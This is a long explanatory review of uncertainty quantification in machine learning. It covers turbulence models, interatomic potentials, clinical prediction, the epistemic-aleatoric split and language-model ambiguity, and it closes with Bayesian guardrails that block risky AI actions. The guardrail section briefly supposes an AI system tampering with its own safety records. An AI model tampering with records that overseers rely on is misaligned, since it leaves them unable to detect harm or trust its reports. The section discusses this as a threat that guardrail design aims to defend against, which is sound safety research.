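Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow usually takes too much computation, so engineers solve equations for the average flow, which need a separate model of the turbulence. Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, trained a network to predict the Reynolds-stress anisotropy, which describes how the strength of the turbulent fluctuations varies with direction. The network learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, with a mean-field posterior over the curves' coefficients. A second output predicts the noise.

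In the first test, they trained the network on flow over hills of four slopes and tested it on a hill with a slope in between. In the second, they trained it on flow over hills and along a flat plate, and tested it on flow through a channel that narrows and widens and over a curved step.

| | Hills of a new slope | New geometries |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.046 | 0.116 |
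| Average stated standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Calibration error | 0.072 | 0.319 |
| Ranking error | 0.115 | 0.665 |

On the new geometries, the typical error was 2.9 times the average stated standard deviation. The prediction intervals contained the true value about 32 percentage points less often than they should have.

Epistemic uncertainty rose, mostly in the parts of the flow that differed most from the training flows. Total uncertainty hardly changed, so the predicted noise must have been lower on average. The noise estimate also comes from a network, so it has to extrapolate too.

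The ranking error measures whether the most uncertain predictions are also the worst. It compares discarding predictions from the highest stated uncertainty down with discarding them from the largest actual error down, and is zero if the two orders match. It was almost six times as high on the new geometries. So although the map of epistemic uncertainty showed roughly where the flow was unfamiliar, the total uncertainty had become a poor guide to which predictions were worst.

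Eidi and colleagues think the mean-field approximation probably contributes. They didn't compare it with a more accurate posterior, so the networks may also just extrapolate alike.

The same method did better when the physics was closer to that in its training data. After training on one array of six wind turbines, it explained 85% to 87% of the variation in the turbulence correction for two other arrays. After training on a single turbine, where no wakes interact, it explained only about 40% to 70%, with a calibration error of 0.11 to 0.14. These tests took the network's inputs from detailed simulations of the new arrays, which an engineer designing a wind farm wouldn't have.

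### Ranking errors and sizing them

People can use uncertainty estimates to rank predictions by how doubtful they are, or to judge how large the errors may be. Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and stated standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The ranking is perfect, so someone with time to check only one prediction would pick the worst. But every error is ten times its stated standard deviation. Multiplying all the standard deviations by ten would correct their size without changing the ranking. A standard deviation of 2.7 for every prediction would be about right overall but useless for choosing which one to check.

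Researchers often use the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error to measure how well the uncertainty ranks predictions by their error. This correlation is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists train neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, which would otherwise take slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three methods on structures of titanium dioxide: a deep ensemble of five networks, a mean-field Bayesian network, and a "radial" one whose random weights share a common scale. They trained each method on 6,330 structures and separately on 1,265, and used the same 781 test structures both times. This tests scarce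 data rather than deliberate extrapolation, though the smaller training set has few examples of some kinds of structure. Errors and standard deviations in the table are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and a lower log loss is better.

| Method | Training structures | Typical error | Average stated standard deviation | Rank correlation | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 6,330 | 39 | 41 | 0.34 | −2.9 |
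| Mean-field | 1,265 | 259 | 115 | 0.28 | −0.5 |
| Radial | 6,330 | 38 | 21 | 0.13 | −2.2 |
| Radial | 1,265 | 466 | 45 | 0.19 | 58 |
| Deep ensemble | 6,330 | 9 | 11 | 0.30 | −4.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,265 | 291 | 46 | 0.45 | −3.3 |

With the smaller training set, the ensemble's typical error was about six times its average predicted standard deviation, and the radial network's was about ten times. A few very large errors account for most of this gap, since the ensemble's mean absolute error was only 35.

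The log loss shows whether the predicted uncertainty was higher where those huge errors occurred. If the ensemble had used its average standard deviation for every structure, its log loss would have been about 18. It was actually −3.3, so the ensemble must have given much higher uncertainty for its worst predictions. The same calculation for the radial network gives about 51, close to the actual 58, so its uncertainty was little or no higher for its worst predictions. Yet the radial network had the best calibration score of the three, another case where a good calibration score did not reveal very large errors.

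Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They trained networks on diamond, graphite and graphene, then predicted the energy of each material as they stretched or compressed its crystal lattice by up to 10%. In the training data, only graphene had been deliberately strained, and by at most 3%. They built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members. Depending on the kind, the members differed in their random starting weights, the resampled data they were trained on, the units that dropout switched off, or the point in training at which they were saved.

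All four predicted graphene and graphite well near their normal spacing. Further away, the stated uncertainty often leveled off, or even shrank, as the errors grew. For diamond, most reference energies were more than one standard deviation from the prediction, when only about a third should have been. The predicted energy also leveled off as the diamond stretched, instead of rising. The stretched and compressed diamond structures barely overlapped with the training data.

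Even on familiar structures, uncertainty estimates that ranked errors well could still be too small. The ensemble trained on resampled data had the strongest correlation between uncertainty and error, but it often understated its errors, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest this happened because many training structures were successive snapshots of the same simulation, so resampling them changed little.

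Using more networks of the same kind may not help with extrapolation. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) points out that networks trained on the same data can extrapolate alike and so make similar errors in unfamiliar surroundings.

A method designed for misspecified models gave better results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) applies Swinburne and Perez's approach, described earlier, to models that are linear in their parameters. The resulting ensembles estimated errors well and bounded the largest ones. However, as in the parabola example, errors on the training data may be a poor guide to errors on very different structures.

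### When the ranking survives and the sizes don't

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, used two general-purpose models trained on large databases of inorganic crystals to predict how strongly molecules stick to surfaces in seven datasets not used in training. They estimated uncertainty with three add-ons to an already trained model, not with a posterior. One measured the distance to the nearest training structures, another was a small network that predicted the size of the error, and the third was an ensemble that varied only the last layer.

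Without any data from the new task, the rank correlation reached 0.76 in the best case but was negative in others. More varied training data helped. Each add-on had a negative correlation on three or four of the seven datasets with the smaller database and the model trained on it, but on only one with the larger database and its model.

The sizes of the uncertainty estimates were much less reliable. Schmid and colleagues measured the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals, a measure with a maximum of 0.5. For some estimators, this gap averaged more than 0.35 over the new datasets, whereas on familiar crystals it never exceeded about 0.1. Uncertainty estimates like these could help a chemist choose which molecules to check with a quantum calculation, but not decide how far to trust a predicted energy.

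The researchers then retrained the add-ons on part of the two datasets where the ranking had failed, and tested them on molecules not used in the retraining. All the rank correlations became positive, and the coverage gap fell below 0.1 in almost every case. The researchers attribute the better coverage to conformal prediction, which compares estimated uncertainties with actual errors on cases with known outcomes and rescales the uncertainties to match. This correction wasn't possible before, because it needs outcomes from the new task.

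Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods in a case where those outcomes are missing. They fitted a curve to data from a limited range using a Gaussian process, a mean-field Bayesian network, a neural network with conformal prediction, and an ensemble whose training penalizes members for being too similar. Inside that range, the methods gave similar forecasts, and their prediction intervals contained the true value about as often as stated. Outside it, their uncertainty bands differed visibly. When the test included points from outside the range, none of the methods matched its stated coverage.

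Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the known ones, so it doesn't cover extrapolation. Haußmann and colleagues note that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can do better than other methods just outside the data. But the four methods' agreement inside the interval is no reason to prefer any of them outside it.

### Patients unlike the training population

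In medicine, a model can meet unfamiliar inputs when a hospital changes its equipment or admits different patients. An early test of uncertainty estimates on hospital records was discouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. They used two datasets, one of 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and one of 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a variational Bayesian network.

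The researchers left groups of patients, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, out of the training data and checked whether the models were less certain about them than about patients like those in the training data. No method could reliably distinguish the withheld groups from the other patients, except for newborns, who differed most from the rest.

Another test multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by a factor of 10 to 10,000 to imitate a faulty device. Most methods became more confident as the factor grew, in line with the theorems about ReLU classifiers. The exceptions included the variational network, which was much worse than the others at predicting deaths, and an ensemble that ties each member to its own random starting point.

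Failing to recognize unfamiliar patients does no harm if the predictions remain good. Models trained on one of the two datasets predicted deaths well on the other, even though the two hardly overlapped. Emergency admissions were more worrying. Given a random patient who died and a random survivor, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time in general, but only 71% to 74% of the time among emergency admissions. The uncertainty estimates were barely better than guessing at recognizing emergency admissions, so doctors would have had little warning that these predictions were worse.

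More recent work on medical images is more encouraging about whether uncertainty estimates can rank predictions by accuracy. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) trained networks to outline tumors on one set of ultrasound images and tested them on another. Accuracy fell significantly on the second set, yet average uncertainty was low for dropout, deep ensembles and a combination of the two. Still, uncertainty was higher where the outlines were less accurate, so a radiologist could use it to decide which parts to check. The low average alone is weak evidence of overconfidence, because most pixels lie far from the tumor's edge and are easy to classify.

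*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of models for signals such as heartbeats and brain waves, recommends deep ensembles with recalibration and describes them as well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. This conclusion is more optimistic than the one Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà reached about hospital records, but the two concern different kinds of data. Recalibration also has the same weakness under distribution shift as temperature scaling.

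### Choosing a cut-off

If a clinic always reviews a fixed share of its cases, such as the most uncertain tenth, its uncertainty estimates only need to rank the cases. *Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment* describes a similar use, in which an ensemble's uncertainty helps sort automated muscle measurements by reliability across several groups of patients.

A clinic that reviews every case above a fixed level of uncertainty also needs the size of the estimates to be accurate. Suppose the level is set so that 10% of cases at the first hospital exceed it. At a second hospital, the errors are three times as large but the stated uncertainties are the same, much as in the turbulence study. The clinic would still review only 10% of cases there, although many more need it. Checking how well the estimates rank the cases would not reveal this problem, because the ranking could still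 be perfect.

*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a study of models that predict the outcomes of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, suggests using a validation set to choose an uncertainty threshold below which predictions reach a given accuracy, such as 90% or 95%. All its patients came from one institution, and it warns that the relation between uncertainty and error may differ elsewhere. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, also advises against assuming that one threshold works everywhere. A hospital that adopts such a model would therefore need to compare the model's predictions with known outcomes for some of its own patients before relying on the threshold.

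## Tests of whether the two measured components track their sources

In the turbulence study, the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty moved in opposite directions on new geometries. Separating them helps people recognize unfamiliar inputs only if the epistemic part responds to missing knowledge and the aleatoric part responds to noise in the outcome. Researchers have tested this by varying the amount of data, the kind of input and the size of the network, and have found that the two parts often don't respond this way.

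### The original experiments

Kendall and Gal concluded that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs while aleatoric uncertainty doesn't. They used Monte Carlo dropout to train one network to estimate distances in outdoor photographs and another to label the parts of road scenes. They trained each network on its full dataset and on smaller portions of it, then tested it on images similar to its training data and on indoor photographs.

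| Task | Training data used | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A quarter | Outdoor | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | All | Outdoor | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | A quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Distance | All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labeling | A quarter | Road scenes | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labeling | All | Road scenes | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labeling | A quarter | Indoor | 0.247 | 10.9 |
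| Labeling | All | Indoor | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Both columns are variances for the distance task. For the labeling task, the aleatoric column is an entropy and the epistemic column is a variance of the network's raw scores, reported in thousandths, so the two can't be added or compared.

Epistemic uncertainty was higher indoors in every comparison, as expected. The aleatoric estimate stayed roughly level for distances but more than doubled for labeling, from 0.111 to 0.264. The labeling result is half of the evidence, and it doesn't fit the conclusion about aleatoric uncertainty.

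The distance results also show that a single measurement of epistemic uncertainty is hard to interpret. The network trained on a quarter of the data had a variance of 7.73 on familiar outdoor images, while the network trained on all of it had a variance of 4.87 on unfamiliar indoor ones. Training on more outdoor images cut the variance on indoor images by two thirds. Kendall and Gal don't report errors on the indoor images, so we can't tell whether the network had learned something useful about indoor scenes or had just become more confident about them.

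They also noticed that the two kinds of uncertainty, each modeled alone, ranked pixels by confidence in much the same way. They suggested that each estimate partly compensates for the other when it is missing.

### How closely the two estimates move together

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked every image in the same order, they would flag the same images, and splitting the uncertainty would add little. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found nearly the same order when they applied the entropy decomposition to twelve common methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

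Some correlation between a model's epistemic and aleatoric estimates is expected. ImageNet has relatively few training examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous, so a model should also have learned less about them. To see how much of the correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues measured how strongly the models' epistemic estimates correlated with human disagreement about each image's label. The correlation was at most 0.45, well below the correlations between the models' epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

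A pair of separate estimators did much better: the entropy of a single network's forecast and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Their rank correlation was only 0.15. The distance was also unrelated to human disagreement, as a purely epistemic measure should be.

The Mahalanobis method was the best of 18 at detecting moderately corrupted images, but it had an unfair advantage because its training used corruptions of exactly that strength. Its lead vanished when the corruptions were slightly stronger. Another method based on distances between features came last. Measuring distance from the training data therefore isn't reliable by itself.

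The measure that theory recommends for a task often did not work best. When the ensemble-like method that was best at detecting corrupted images used mutual information instead of its best-performing summary of the forecasts, it did no better than an ordinary single network. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar result from ValUES, a benchmark for models that label every pixel. The paper also criticizes the benchmark for simulating ambiguity by flipping labels at random, which a simple model could learn perfectly.

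The aleatoric estimates also had problems. For almost all methods on ImageNet, the correlation between the best available uncertainty estimate and human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. Ties in the human data make a perfect correlation impossible, but nobody knows the highest achievable correlation. Mucsányi and colleagues caution that they tested only classification, with models trained on plenty of data. The two estimates might separate better when data are scarce and epistemic uncertainty is larger.

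### Less disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested epistemic uncertainty on small datasets. They expected it to fall with more training data and rise with more parameters, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and separate networks with dropout, varying the layer width and the number of training images.

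On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it was expected to be highest. Larger networks were no less accurate, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the result.

The expectation about parameters is questionable, because extra weights don't necessarily make a network's predictions more varied. The effect depends on the approximation; for example, widening mean-field networks made their predictions less certain, as described earlier. But Fellaji and Pennerath also tested whether the CIFAR-10 networks could recognize photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. Large networks trained on few images and small networks trained on many did worse than chance. Their epistemic estimates were typically lower on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones, which is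 a failure regardless of how network size should affect epistemic uncertainty.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Suppose half of all trained networks assign probability 1 to an image showing a cat, and the other half assign probability 1 to it showing a dog. An ensemble of many such networks has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose we then group the networks at random, average the forecasts within each group and treat each group as a single model.

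| Networks in each group | Overall forecast of cat | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 5 | 50% | 0.83 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 12 | 50% | 0.94 bits | 0.06 bits |

The networks and the overall forecast are the same in every row, but averaging hides the disagreement within each group, and the formula then counts that disagreement as aleatoric. Kirsch proves that the disagreement between groups vanishes as the groups grow. In an experiment with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information on images of house numbers shrank with larger groups and became somewhat worse at distinguishing those images from familiar ones.

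Kirsch suggests that a wide network might contain many smaller predictors and average them internally, so that several wide networks would behave like several large groups. To test this, Kirsch searched a single wide network for ten sub-networks that each classified MNIST digits well. The sub-networks' disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. A similar method gave mixed results on large pretrained image models, improving some measures but worsening calibration. Kirsch says these results fit the explanation but don't prove it.

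### A limit in the entropy formula

Part of the decline has a simpler mathematical cause. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks give the less likely of two classes an average probability of 2%, for a total uncertainty of 0.14 bits. The epistemic part is largest when four networks give that class 0% and the fifth gives it 10%. In that case, 0.094 bits are aleatoric and 0.048 are epistemic, so the epistemic share can't exceed 34%. With fifty networks, one could give that class 100% and the other 49 could give it 0%. The average would still be 2%, but all the uncertainty would be epistemic.

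This restriction applies only when aleatoric uncertainty is at most $\log(2)/N$ for $N$ networks, which is 0.2 bits for five networks and 0.02 bits for fifty. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two classes, but for more classes it is still a conjecture supported by simulations. They argue that larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their predictions fall in the restricted region and the epistemic share shrinks. They don't claim this is the only cause.

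Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average. In the cat-and-dog example, two networks chosen at random agree half the time, so their average mutual information is 0.5 bits instead of 1. With five networks it is 0.83 bits. Epistemic estimates from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. When Christensen and colleagues corrected for this bias, the average epistemic estimate changed little as they added networks.

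Their experiments also show that a smaller epistemic estimate can still be useful. They trained networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters on some classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST and tested whether the uncertainty estimates distinguished the remaining classes. As the networks grew, the epistemic share fell to about 20%, yet the smaller estimates ranked images better and detection of the unfamiliar classes improved. But the aleatoric estimate often detected these classes better than the epistemic one, which again suggests that the two don't measure separate things.

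### Ambiguous questions and language models

For language models, researchers often treat ambiguity in the question as aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name a sport. A clear question about an obscure fact raises epistemic uncertainty instead.

Many estimators measure how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. If every question has one right answer, any spread must come from ignorance. But if some questions are ambiguous, a model that gives two answers a probability of 50% each may be guessing which one is right, or it may know that both are equally common.

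Tomov and colleagues (2025) found that estimators that do well on clear questions fall to near chance on ambiguous ones. To test this, they needed to know how probable each answer should be, which they estimated for one dataset from how often each answer appears alongside the question's keywords in a large collection of text (*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models*, 2026). *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, also describes a significant loss of performance on ambiguous queries.

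*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct responses had higher uncertainty when a question had several correct answers, which made them harder to tell apart from wrong ones. When a question was underspecified, models often picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was low. They almost never asked for clarification. Comparing several models wouldn't reveal the ambiguity if they all chose the same interpretation. Some models did better when asked to state their uncertainty in words.

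One response, in *From Answers to Interpretations*, is to generate plausible interpretations of the question before the model answers and estimate aleatoric uncertainty from those alone. Variation in the answers can be a misleading measure of ambiguity. If a model is asked "Who won the championship?" and doesn't know who won any championship, its answers will vary even after someone names the sport. And if the same team won under both interpretations, the answers will agree even though the question is ambiguous. The paper reports that its method detects ambiguity better, needs less computation and picks up less epistemic uncertainty.

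*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the usual uncertainty scores but adds information about whether the question is ambiguous. This improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. But the method needs training questions labeled as ambiguous or clear, and such labels don't exist for every subject.

### Objections to the definitions

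The problems so far could come from poor estimation, but several researchers argue that the quantities being estimated are also flawed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identify inconsistencies in both parts of the entropy decomposition and question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of the two parts.

One reasonable requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance. Mutual information fails this requirement, since it was lower for the wholly unknown coin than for the lopsided one. Another possible requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when all the hypotheses move by the same amount. Suppose the chance of harm from one chemical is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and the chance from another is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. The hypotheses are equally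 far apart, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first chemical and 0.11 bits for the second. The variance between the hypotheses is 0.01 for both.

Whether the difference in mutual information is a flaw depends on the loss. Under logarithmic loss, confusing 0% with 20% is a worse mistake than confusing 40% with 60%, so the second chemical should have the higher epistemic uncertainty. Under squared error, the two mistakes are equally bad.

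Bickford Smith and colleagues base their alternative on this dependence on the loss. They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different things, including noise in the training data, noise in the evaluation data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. An earlier version of their paper gives the example of tossing a fair coin to learn its bias. The tosses are as random as they can be, and their total entropy grows with every toss, but the uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero.

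They also argue that the aleatoric and epistemic terms are only estimates of how much uncertainty more data would leave and how much it would remove. For the wholly unknown coin, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss. If it has two heads, they will remove all of it. The epistemic estimate of 0.28 bits is wrong in both cases, even though the inference was exact.

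The proposed replacement defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and reducible uncertainty as how much further data is expected to lower that loss. For the factory's solvent, the best action was to buy the $30 mask. If the analysts could learn whether the solvent is harmful, there would be only a 5% chance that they would need the mask, so its expected cost would be $1.50 and the other $28.50 is reducible. But if they plan to test only other solvents, and those tests reveal nothing about this one, none of the $30 is reducible. Analysts using this definition must therefore specify which data they will collect, and this requirement matters most in an extrapolation region.

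Jiménez and colleagues want to keep the concept of epistemic uncertainty but broaden it. They argue that many methods miss part of the random error as well as the systematic error discussed earlier. Suppose ten networks learn from the same ten coin tosses, seven of which were heads, and all forecast a 70% chance of heads. Their forecasts don't differ at all, yet with another ten tosses they might all have been 50% or 90%, since the share of heads typically varies by about 14 percentage points between samples of that size.

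One test used 20 datasets from the same source, with ten networks trained on each, to measure what a deep ensemble misses. The variation among all 200 networks was greater than the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Other methods also gave estimates that were too low. However, Jain and Bates's results suggest that the missing part may often be the smaller one.

Jiménez and colleagues also list distributional uncertainty, a separate source of epistemic uncertainty that arises when the training data differ from the data the model is used on. For example, a hospital might record blood sugar in different units from the hospital that supplied the training data. A normal reading of 6 in the new units would be dangerously low in the old ones. Every network trained on the first hospital's data could wrongly predict that the patient is in danger, because none accounts for a change of units.

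For safety-critical uses, they recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is sensible, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold. On the California house prices, a deep ensemble greatly overestimated its uncertainty, and almost all of its predicted variance was epistemic.

### Alternative formulas and the case for an imperfect split

Changing the formula solves some of these problems. A variance-based decomposition treats the two chemicals above alike. Other decompositions start from a chosen loss function, but Mucsányi and colleagues tested one of these, the Bregman decomposition, and found that its two parts were also strongly correlated. No formula based only on the networks' forecasts can detect a mistake that every network makes.

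*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds to variance and entropy a bias term, which compares the model with something outside it, such as observed outcomes. In principle, this addresses the objection about systematic error, but the forecaster lacks those outcomes where the model is extrapolating.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model that first predicts features people can understand and then uses them to make its final prediction. It measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble and learns a separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions, while aleatoric uncertainty was almost the same for right and wrong ones. The aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only when the training labels included it.

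The standard decomposition can also be useful when it is inaccurate. In active learning, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing data by mutual information worked better than by total entropy, even though mutual information was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information better measures how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which matters more when choosing a few points at a time.

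Some tasks don't require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates distinguished correct from incorrect predictions almost as well on heavily corrupted images as on ordinary ones, even as accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the estimates became worse at this as accuracy fell.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared three tests: detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing data for active learning, and predicting regret, the extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The tests ranked the same methods differently. Rankings can differ because the tests reward different things. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin and forecasts 50% has no regret if the coin is fair, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs should still flag the case. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty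 Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) offers a more direct test, with 13 partly artificial datasets whose posteriors are known, so researchers can compare uncertainty estimates with the correct values.

### What a low reading is worth

A low epistemic reading is more reassuring the less often unfamiliar inputs also get low readings. Suppose 5% of a model's inputs are unfamiliar and 90% of the familiar ones get low readings.

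| Unfamiliar cases with a low reading | Chance a case is unfamiliar after a low reading | After a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 85% | 4.7% | 7% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 3% |

In the first row, a low reading halves the chance that the case is unfamiliar, and a high reading makes it about five times as likely. In the second row, a low reading barely changes that chance. In the third row, which resembles the worst results of Fellaji and Pennerath, a low reading slightly raises it.

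Users rarely know which row describes their model, because finding out requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. Without one, a low epistemic reading is weak evidence that an input is familiar. The reading can also be low on an unfamiliar input because the hypotheses the method compared extrapolate to similar predictions, because the approximation lost their disagreement, or because averaging hid it.

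## Choosing actions by the average prediction or by a cautious hypothesis

People often have to act without knowing whether a model has seen cases like theirs. If a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty isn't enough to reassure them, they could act on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible instead of the average prediction. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for guardrails, which are programs that check each action an AI system proposes and block it if the risk of harm is too high. The true probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is true, and nobody knows that, so Bengio and colleagues look for an upper bound on the probability.

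In one thought experiment, the members of a committee of wise people hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' forecasts weights them equally, so if only the right member foresees harm, the average probability of harm can be low. If one member of a committee of twenty is certain of harm and the other nineteen are certain of safety, the average is 5%, and a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The most pessimistic member's probability of harm, however, can never be lower than the right member's.

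The 5% is still the best figure for minimizing expected loss. But because it is an average, it can't guarantee that a guardrail will keep the true probability of harm below a limit.

### Which theories count as plausible

Real theories are not all equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues consult only those with enough posterior probability. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep theory $n$ if

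$$P(\tau_n\mid D)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(\tau_m\mid D)$$

The set includes a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total posterior of that theory and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns to harm. With $\alpha=1$, the set contains only the top theory, so the rule is the same as forecasting from the MAP estimate. Lowering $\alpha$ admits more theories.

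| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The average probability of harm here is 0.009 + 0.0014 + 0.0285, or about 0.039, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the action would be allowed. With $\alpha=0.05$, the third theory is excluded and the bound is only 0.02, which makes the cautious rule less cautious than the average. With $\alpha=0.02$, the third theory is included, the bound rises to 0.95, and the guardrail blocks the action.

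By the theorem, if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm stays at or below the bound at all times and for every action. The data can come from a changing source, as long as the true theory describes the changes. The action doesn't have to resemble anything tried before, so the guarantee extends to extrapolation regions.

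The proof shows that the true theory's posterior rarely falls far below its prior. One divided by that posterior does not increase on average as data arrive. For the lopsided coin from earlier, suppose heads-heavy is true and has a prior of 0.5, so one divided by its posterior starts at 2. A head, which has a 99% chance, lowers this to 1.01, and a tail, which has a 1% chance, raises it to 100. The average is 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 100, which is again 2. A positive quantity that does not increase on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. In general, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that low, the true theory stays in the set, so the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true theory's forecast.

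### Why the truth needs prior weight

To choose $\alpha$, someone has to judge how much prior probability the unknown truth received. If the third theory is true and had a prior of 0.1, a cutoff of 0.02 gives a guarantee of only about 80%, and a cutoff of 0.05 gives about 50%.

The required cutoff can be tiny. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a cautious AI system that uses Bayesian prediction and favors theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee would then need a cutoff below 4 × 10⁻³², which would admit a vast number of strange theories.

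If the prior gives the truth no weight, no cutoff works. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true coin is fair but the model contains only two coins, biased equally in opposite directions. The posterior keeps swinging from one to the other. Suppose the coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, and heads means harm. Whenever tails are ahead by eight, the heads-heavy coin has less than 4% of the posterior. A guardrail with a cutoff of 0.05 would then estimate the risk of harm at 40%, while the true risk is 50%.

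A missing theory can cause a much larger error. If nobody had thought of the third theory in the table, the other two would have posteriors of about 0.93 and 0.07, and the bound would be at most 0.02 for any cutoff. Looking for the worst case doesn't help when every hypothesis is wrong in the same direction, as with the straight lines fitted to a parabola.

The cautious set can help when the included theories have one that the data can't test. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories about an AI system's safety records. Under the first, "harm" means that harm occurred, and under the second, it means that the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so their relative weights don't change. A low enough cutoff keeps both in the set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first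 attempt to tamper.

### An experiment with exploding machines

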